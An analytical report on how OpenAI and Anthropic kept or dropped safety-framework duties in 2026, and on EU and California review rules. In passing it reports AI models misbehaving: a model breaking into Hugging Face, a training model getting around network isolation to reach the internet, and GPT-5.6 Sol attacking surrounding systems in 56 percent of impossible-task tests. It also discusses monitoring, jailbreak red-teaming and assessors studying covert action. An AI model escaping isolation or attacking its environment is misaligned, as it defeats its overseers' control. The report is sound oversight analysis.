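- **Response.** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

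On 1 September OpenAI added a passage headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

Together these texts could count as a Critical standard for cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI had at least part of the security half on 7 August and published the rest on 1 September. The public therefore learned what OpenAI required of a Critical model only two days before release, and four days after OpenAI restarted the large training run.

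These requirements may not amount to a standard. OpenAI did not identify them in any of these posts as the standard its framework called for. The September requirements are goals without pass marks. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but did not say what rate it had required. OpenAI also wrote the September requirements around one model and one kind of risk. The framework's Critical rows for biology and self-improvement are still blank.

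OpenAI said it would publish more about its tests in Astra's system card. A system card can show which safeguards a model has, but readers would also need to know what requirements OpenAI had set before it saw the test results.

### What OpenAI halted

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Eleven days later, a "significant number" of workloads were still paused, but some Astra training and testing continued because it met the requirements.

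The longest hold was on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the largest on 28 August. It also paused certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra. OpenAI attributed that pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident and gave no exact dates, so it is hard to say how much of it was part of the Critical halt.

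OpenAI kept each workload paused until the new controls were in place. This was stricter than the framework, under which OpenAI could have ended the halt by specifying a standard. But stopping work piece by piece was looser than the framework, which has no provision for it.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Some of the work that continued was necessary for safety, since developers can't teach a model to refuse attackers' requests without training it, or find out how dangerous it is without running it. OpenAI described the smaller runs in August as a way to study the model's behaviour, check safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A total halt might have left Astra less safe. The 2023 version of the rule made an exception for this kind of work, which OpenAI could have kept when it rewrote the rule in 2025. But the company did not say it had stopped all other training of Astra, so an outsider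 can't tell whether it would have satisfied the old rule either.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. It announced no such change in its August and September posts, so this provision does not explain why work continued.

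Even a partial halt required substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). Constantin described this as a fifth of the whole machine, which is an overstatement because OpenAI's figure does not cover all its computing.

### The safeguards Astra had

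OpenAI justifies releasing Astra by citing several layers of protection. The model's refusal rate is 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also look for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Separate monitors can stop the model if it appears to be acting without authorization. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

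OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The company cautioned that it had run these tests without its normal cyber safeguards, so the figures do not reflect ordinary use.

These results are better evidence about Astra at release than about Astra in development, when Critical safeguards are due. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or other use in which its models had tools. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the model in the Hugging Face incident went unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after seeing the test results. If Astra had already reached the Critical level by then, part of the protection came late.

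The new controls soon failed at least once. On 20 September a research model in training got around the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, states that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident shows that the isolation OpenAI had required in August was not yet reliable, but because it happened in training, it does not show that Astra's safeguards at release were inadequate. The September pause also seems to have been much broader than the one in August, so OpenAI could evidently have stopped more of its work when the Critical duty began to apply.

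### Labels for each duty

| Duty in the 2025 framework | Outcome | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a Critical standard for cybersecurity | Cannot be judged from public evidence | A dated internal text that OpenAI treats as the standard |
| Halt development until then | Cannot be judged. Kept if a standard existed on 7 August, dropped if not | The date of that text, and a list of the Astra training that continued in August |
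| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Cannot be judged | The date when Astra reached Critical, and the company's full assessment of its safeguards |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Dropped so far, and "kept late" if OpenAI publishes a new version | The new version |
| Review the framework at least once a year | Cannot be judged | A record of a review by 15 April 2026 |

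OpenAI could object to the fourth label because it had written only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework and had not promised to do so. Still, the update was the natural place to set a Critical standard, and without it the public had nothing to compare with OpenAI's safeguards for Astra.

### The unfinished revision

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate, but it gave no date. According to Constantin, the company explained that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. That explanation is odd for the Critical level, because OpenAI had introduced the halt and the blank standard only in April 2025.

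When OpenAI designated the model two weeks later in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. The recent entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, which run to 9 November, do not include a newer version. OpenAI has not announced any internal amendment to the framework.

It is also unclear who is doing the work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the company needed a Critical standard (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

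*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes a different sort of rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

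Under this proposal, OpenAI would need an argument for continuing each run before it went on, whatever level the model had reached, so the requirement would not depend on OpenAI first recognizing that a model was Critical. That would fix the main problem of August, when the requirements came after the test results. It might also remove the need for a fixed Critical standard, much as Anthropic replaced its undefined ASL-4 with arguments about risk. However, each developer would write the arguments for its own runs, and without a published minimum, outsiders would have trouble telling whether those arguments were getting weaker.

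By 18 November OpenAI had introduced the safety cases it had earlier proposed, according to its post on managing frontier risk. OpenAI wrote that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It had held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also wrote that it believed developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, a more concrete rule than most of those it had published in August.

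The 2025 framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers, but in its November post OpenAI wrote only that the group "may" review the company's determinations. This could be casual wording, and the framework's rule is still in force as far as anyone knows. A new version of the framework would show whether OpenAI meant to change the rule.

### What outside assessors may learn

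On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organizations had agreed to work inside the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

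The assessors' findings may show how well the new safeguards work, but no assessor has been publicly assigned to establish when OpenAI wrote a Critical standard or which Astra training it halted in August.

Their access is also limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

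thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo's terms show what its readers will and won't get. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The company may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is considerably better than a private report to the board, though readers may still have to take some conclusions on trust.

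OpenAI has since suggested a version of the Critical duty for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They argued that common standards would let a company take more precautions without falling behind its competitors, and cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause.

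This proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards worked before a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI did not do this publicly with Astra. Everyone would also need to agree on the threshold. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

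## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its dated goals

Unlike OpenAI, which has a strict rule for Critical models but no date for publishing the standard behind it, Anthropic now has many dated goals and few strict rules. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped its pledge to stop if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low, and undertook instead to publish a list of safety goals with target dates. (It had dropped its ASL-4 pledge a year earlier.) By late November Anthropic had closed five of the eight original goals. It reported success on four and retired the fifth 18 days after the deadline, with some of the work not done as intended.

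### A firm duty to publish soft goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of ambitious but achievable goals. Anthropic must share the full text with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees, and publish a redacted version. It must also report whether it has met the goals, and set new ones when it has. Anthropic stated all these requirements as things it "will" do, but it described the goals themselves as "not hard commitments", only public goals against which it would openly grade its progress.

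Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, promises to install an alarm on its weight storage before it trains a model that criminals would want to steal, and to stop training if the alarm isn't ready. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, Larkfield would instead announce a goal of installing the alarm by 1 July. Outsiders could check whether it met that date much more easily than they could check the abilities of an unreleased model. But if Larkfield missed the date, it would owe the public an explanation and could keep training.

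Anthropic also made a weak commitment not to lower the Roadmap's goals. It may change them, but it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. It can still lower a goal if it changes its mind about how best to reduce a risk. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, but Anthropic did not name anyone who must approve changes to the Roadmap.

Anthropic expects the goals to act as a "forcing function", a public target that gets busy departments to work together. In its announcement, the company credited the old policy with this effect on its ASL-3 protections, particularly the classifiers that block dangerous weapons content.

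### What replaced the pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that this pledge always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only extreme emergencies. From 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many readers still took the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

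Version 3.0 keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their protection, and delay if it has to.

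Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay anything for this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the list leaves out the case where Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. He considers this the most likely case.

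In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest version in November, stated that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement requires it to pause.

The remaining promises to delay depend heavily on what "highly capable" means, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is running at double its usual rate, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective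 scale, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. It explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that this had proved difficult to define. The choice is defensible, but it means Anthropic could come to depend on AI for much of its research without triggering either promise.

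Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May, making it harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, whereas in February it only had to help expert teams significantly. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far beyond it as in February. In late November the Roadmap still used the February wording.

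### The February goals and their results

Anthropic (2026) publishes the current Roadmap with a log of twelve changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the earlier wording of each closed goal. The results below are the company's own account as of late November.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | Changes | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished the report on 29 March; announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal | Kept |
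| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects, with further goals for each | 1 April 2026 | Moved one follow-on deadline from 15 May to 30 September | Started two by 2 April; later called both "broadly achieved" | Kept for the start; see below for the follow-on goals |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal | Kept, or kept up to a week late |
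| Uphold Claude's Constitution through checks on training and alignment | 1 October 2026 | Reworded one deadline on 10 July | Retired the goal on 19 October, with parts not done as intended | Kept in part, dropped in part |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Kept, early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Still running | Not yet due |
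| Move toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Still running | Not yet due |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Added two areas on 19 October | Still running | Not yet due |

The two April goals were easy. Anthropic set them less than six weeks before they were due and wrote that it was "highly confident" of meeting both. Stating its confidence in advance was a good idea because it lets readers tell safe promises from ambitious ones.

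Anthropic met its data-retention goal, but the goal committed it to little. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic undertook to write a report on how different retention rules could improve safeguards and then, within six weeks, to set a new goal or announce that it would not. It finished the report and announced that it would not set a new goal. It said that it was already working on retention for certain future models and that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but the public no longer has a date by which to check.

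Anthropic's log does not give the date it published the framework for its policy roadmap. It records only that Anthropic considered the goal complete by 8 July, a week after the target. The quality of the proposals is harder to judge, because Anthropic had promised only that they would be ambitious and would manage risk without unnecessarily limiting AI's benefits. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that its framework concentrated on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, although policymakers might also need to control the pace of development.

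The most impressive result is in internal red-teaming. In February, Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, because it still had research to do. It built an automated system and compared it with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight questions that the classifiers were supposed to block, each tested against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

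Even so, this comparison differs slightly from the test Anthropic set. The target was the *collective* ability of hundreds of participants, who might together find many different weaknesses, and the best single submission doesn't measure that. The February goal also covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, whereas Anthropic described the October comparison as covering biological ones. The company judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate" and plans a longer post about them. Rating the goal as "kept" seems fair, but the rating depends on that judgement.

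### The moonshot projects

Anthropic started its two moonshot projects in April and gave each a deadline. The first was a small mock-up of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. For Phase 1, due on 15 May, Anthropic had to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The second project, due on 30 September, was a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic could trace them to a particular set of weights. This would help it notice if an intruder had altered or replaced the model.

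On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. The company wanted to use the same resources for its broader security goal, which it thought would bring greater safety benefits. Early discussions had also made the company doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

Any verdict depends first on whether this change was legitimate. Under the labels used here, Anthropic replaced the deadline before it fell due. The new date also fits the original February goal, which gave each project six months to produce a working answer to its main questions. An outsider can't establish whether Anthropic broke its rule against lowering goals because it could not achieve them. Anthropic attributed the delay to priorities, but a company with too few security engineers for two projects would also have to choose between them. Staffing plans from before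 and after 5 May would help settle the question, as would evidence that work on the broader goal sped up.

The October results need to be checked against three parts of the promise:

- **The inventory.** Anthropic reported that it had made one and had begun putting the controls into production.
- **The cost and timeline analysis.** Anthropic built test environments to measure the effect on productivity and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. It published no estimates and did not mention a finished analysis.
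- **The physical controls.** Anthropic did not focus on these, "in favor of other work".

Phase 1 explicitly required an analysis, so a strict assessment should focus on that more than on the missing physical controls, which are the more obvious gap but belonged to the project as a whole and not clearly to Phase 1. On a generous reading, Anthropic did more than it promised, since it built working environments when it had committed only to an inventory and an analysis. It even planned to run models in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May. Phase 1 is best labelled "cannot be judged from public evidence", because it is unclear whether the analysis exists. Anthropic has since removed the whole project from the Roadmap as completed, so the physical controls no longer have a deadline.

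Anthropic probably kept the promise about provable inference. It reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from specific model weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and caught one harmless glitch. It also renamed the project "inference verification", saying that "provable" suggested a narrower approach than it needed. The April and May descriptions had called for proof, so whether Anthropic kept the promise depends partly on how strong the prototype's guarantee is.

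The Roadmap's main text mistakenly gave the Phase 1 deadline as 15 September until 29 July, when it was corrected to 30 September, the date already recorded in the public log. Without that earlier log entry, the correction would have looked like another postponement.

### The Constitution goal

In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic publicly describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. The goal related to this document combined several promises, so one label cannot describe the outcome well.

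| What Anthropic planned | What it reported on 19 October | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in step with the one it uses | It had done so | Kept |
| Run a systematic check on a representative sample of training data and rewards | It ran the check at first, then stopped running it routinely | Dropped after a start |
| Use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments | All recent system cards include such evidence | Kept |
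| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that its models are aligned | It did some of this, but less than it had intended | Dropped in part |
| Assess internal models that pose notable new risks | It reported on "all assessed models" without listing the internal ones | Cannot be judged |

Anthropic changed the deadline for the goal in the first row. In February it promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the starting point to the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. Suppose Larkfield rewrites its constitution on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. It would have to publish the new text by 30 May under the February wording, but by 29 September under the July wording. The later starting point is reasonable because an unused draft affects nobody, but it can give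 the company months of extra time.

Anthropic stopped the training-data check because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A more recent run on a sample also flagged nothing. These results could mean that other reviews already catch the same problems, which would leave little reason to repeat the check, or that the check is poor at finding them. Anthropic could test this by planting known violations in the data and seeing whether the check caught them, but it did not report such a test in its October entry. It also did not say when the routine checks stopped, so they may have ended before or after 1 October.

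In February, Anthropic wrote that it had done several limited red-teaming exercises and would need more before it could call the work thorough. In October, it admitted that it had done less red-teaming than it had planned when it wrote the goal. It had been highly confident about every part of the assessments that did not involve interpretability, which would seem to include red-teaming. It had been only moderately confident about interpretability, but that part turned out better.

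Anthropic announced on 19 October that it was retiring the goal, which was already overdue. If it had reduced or replaced the goal in September, the label "replaced before it fell due" would have applied. The best single label is "dropped", because some deliverables were incomplete and the only remaining commitment is to keep the public Constitution current. Anthropic said it was reconsidering which alignment goals were most effective and would publish more about its thinking.

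Since then the Roadmap has had no dated goal specifically for alignment, one of its four main areas. The "eyes on everything" goal partly overlaps with alignment, since it includes looking for concerning behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time its models can automate research, but it no longer has a date for them.

### Grading and Risk Reports

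Anthropic sets its own goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". Public results such as the system cards can support some of Anthropic's claims, but for the moonshot projects readers have little beyond the company's own summary.

Anthropic says it redacted the public Roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. Both reasons are sensible, especially for security goals. But the broad security goal requires "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and if any redactions affect that list, outsiders can't count how many Anthropic has completed. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in its Risk Reports, but it adopted no such rule for the Roadmap.

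Employees are better placed to check, because they have the full text. They can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, but missing a Roadmap goal is not in itself a violation, because Anthropic never committed to meeting the goals. An employee would have a stronger case if the company failed to report a missed goal or reported it falsely.

The Risk Reports are a firmer duty. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, describing the risks from its models, its safeguards, and its reasons for continuing development and deployment. Each report must also cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The first came out with version 3.0 on 24 February and ran to 104 pages, according to thezvi, so the second was due by 24 August. In October Anthropic mentioned findings it had published in "Risk Reports", and the plural suggests at least one more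 had come out. But neither the Roadmap nor version 3.4 of the policy gives the date of a second report, so it is unclear whether the company kept to its schedule.

thezvi worried that six months was a long time when new models appeared every two. The policy partly deals with this. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under version 3.4, a regular report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, which gives the company time to finish it but makes it slightly less current.

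Anthropic must get outside review of its reports only when a model is "highly capable" and the redactions are so heavy that readers could not properly assess Anthropic's conclusions. Since February, Anthropic has loosened one internal check and strengthened two others. It used to have to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now has to share them with only 200 employees at minimum. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also promised a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures.

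### The next deadlines

In October Anthropic added two policy goals, more than three months after closing the previous one. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent. On 24 November the Roadmap still listed this proposal as due.

The second goal, due on 15 January 2027, is to either publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why Anthropic decided not to. Anthropic can therefore meet this goal without proposing anything, much as it completed the data-retention goal without setting a new goal.

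Two of the remaining February goals are due on 1 January 2027. In one, Anthropic aims to build a system that investigates attacks effectively with "minimal or no human involvement", starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. It has not published a number for "effective" or "minimal", so anyone assessing the goal would need examples of completed investigations and the hours people spent on them.

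The "eyes on everything" goal is even looser. Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. In the Roadmap, it promises only to move "toward" this, which it could do by adding one more set of records. In the policy, it says it will "achieve" it as part of its response to automated research. Outsiders can judge Anthropic better against the policy's stricter wording, but the policy sets no date for this commitment.

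Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then. Its broad security goal is not among those it expects to have finished, and is not due until July 2027. That goal is meant to strengthen the company's defenses against theft of its model weights and tampering with its training. If both forecasts are right, the models could arrive several months before the security work is complete.

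### The dispute over goals and commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends dropping what he calls the implied unilateral commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he and Anthropic reasoned that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

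Anthropic adds that the evidence is often too ambiguous to convince anyone else that a pause is justified. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. It supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Some of the safeguards that higher levels might have required were also beyond any single company. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

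thezvi replies that the purpose of the levels was to tie Anthropic's hands. It would have had to act when action became expensive, or at least admit that it had not. Under the new policy the central requirement is a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic decides which arguments are strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough. He concludes that almost nothing in the policy now constrains decisions about releasing models, and that outsiders simply have to trust the company.

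This is a good answer to Karnofsky's point about incentives. Removing the pause makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also makes the admission less useful, since nothing has to follow from it. Anthropic also still has some of the old incentive not to admit it, because calling a model "highly capable" can oblige the company to delay or to accept an outside review.

thezvi goes slightly too far when he writes that there is no gate before deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, and the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on comparisons with other developers' risks. thezvi welcomes the second check but wants it to apply to any substantial increase in capabilities. His objection is better put as a complaint that the people at the gate have no fixed standard to apply.

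Williams and Freund's view was rather negative at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for reckless competitors had made the pledge conditional. They would rather have an honest account of a company's constraints than a promise it will not keep. Existing safeguards also remained in place, and the Roadmap's near-term goals are more concrete than an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic never properly defined.

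They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a costly signal that others might have taken seriously. If Anthropic instead reported high risk and continued as before, it would attract much less attention. thezvi also counts the harm to people who relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that some people have lost trust and say that Anthropic can rebuild it only by following through.

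Karnofsky and thezvi do agree that Risk Reports have one advantage, which is that their writers have less reason to hide bad news because a report does not automatically block a release. Anthropic's October entry on the Constitution goal gives this some support. The company disclosed that it had done less red-teaming than intended, though it could have called the work complete and few outsiders could have objected.

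Karnofsky thinks the policy still pushes the company to do difficult safety work, and thezvi disagrees. The best evidence for Karnofsky's view so far is the red-teaming result, a hard goal that Anthropic finished almost three months early. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would have built the same system without a public deadline. The Constitution goal supports thezvi's view, because the visible consequence of Anthropic falling short was a paragraph in a log.

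He also objects to the goals themselves, writing that monitoring, better security and red-teaming are worth having but do not address the main danger of automated research, which is that AI systems could improve very quickly and escape human control. Anthropic's new goal on the pace of development covers part of this concern, but any proposal would be addressed to governments and would not limit Anthropic's own pace.

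Williams and Freund suggest a compromise in which Anthropic makes more unconditional promises that are relatively undemanding. It could commit a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment to the Roadmap's goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. A minimum for each goal would have made the moonshot delay in May easier to assess, because Anthropic would have had to keep people on the project or openly break the promise. The drawback, which Anthropic would raise, is that a fixed minimum would have kept people on the less useful task if the broader security work really was more valuable that spring.

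Williams and Freund hope other developers will copy the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but fear that some will copy only the weaker promises. thezvi doubts that the approach would work even if other developers copied all of it. He is prepared to take Anthropic's safety arguments seriously, but he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments.

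## Review and update duties in European and American law

Anthropic owes the public an explanation when it misses a goal on its Roadmap, but it breaks no externally enforceable rule. Lawmakers have made some other duties about safety frameworks enforceable. In the European Union, companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

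Neither the EU code nor California's SB 53 contains a general ban on weakening a framework. A developer that reviewed its framework on time and weakened it would normally still comply with SB 53, but it could violate the EU code, which requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art".

| Duty | Trigger | What the developer owes | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: assess the framework | Reasonable grounds to doubt the framework or the developer's adherence to it, or 12 months | An assessment of both | Whichever trigger comes first | Nobody automatically |
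| EU code: update the framework | The framework is out of date or below the state of the art | A new version with a changelog | Without undue delay, then five business days to send it | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53: review the framework | The passing of a year | A review, and an update "as appropriate" | At least once a year | Nobody |
| SB 53: publish changes | A "material modification" | The modified framework and a justification | 30 days | The public |

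### When a European framework needs another look

The Safety and Security chapter, one of three in the EU code, concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". A signatory must have an approved framework at least two weeks before it puts such a model on the market (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

The company must then reassess the framework every 12 months, counting from the model's release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework no longer works or that the company is no longer following it. Such grounds include a planned change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a material change in what a model can do. The incident can involve a similar model from another company. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections,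 releases a model on 1 March 2027. Its assessment is due by 1 March 2028. But if a rival's comparable model causes a disaster in July 2027 that casts doubt on Larkfield's safeguards, Larkfield must reassess sooner.

In the assessment, the company considers whether the framework suits how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It also records every time it has not followed the framework since the last assessment, explains why, and makes a plan to fix any problem that could recur. This is more demanding than OpenAI's voluntary promise of a yearly review, which doesn't specify what the review must cover.

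OpenAI has signed the code, and in the summer of 2026 it had at least two plausible reasons for an early assessment. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, but that promise doesn't show whether it carried out the assessment the code requires. Companies don't have to publish these assessments or send them to the AI Office, though they must keep track of their main decisions and be ready to produce evidence on request.

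A company that updates its framework must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. It must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The public may see less, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive security and commercial details. These rules make checking easier for the regulator, which can compare two full texts, than for the watchdog groups and academics who have done most of it so far.

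The AI Office also receives a report on each model, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. The company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it intends to add. A company could therefore review its framework only once a year, but it would still have to update the AI Office on its most capable models in between.

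### Tiers that no model has reached

The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, based on what models can do, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these risks, at least one tier must be one that the signatory's model has not reached. For other risks, signatories may use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable.

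The framework must also outline the safeguards each tier would require. Each time a model reaches the highest tier, the framework no longer has an unreached tier, so the company must define another and outline safeguards for it.

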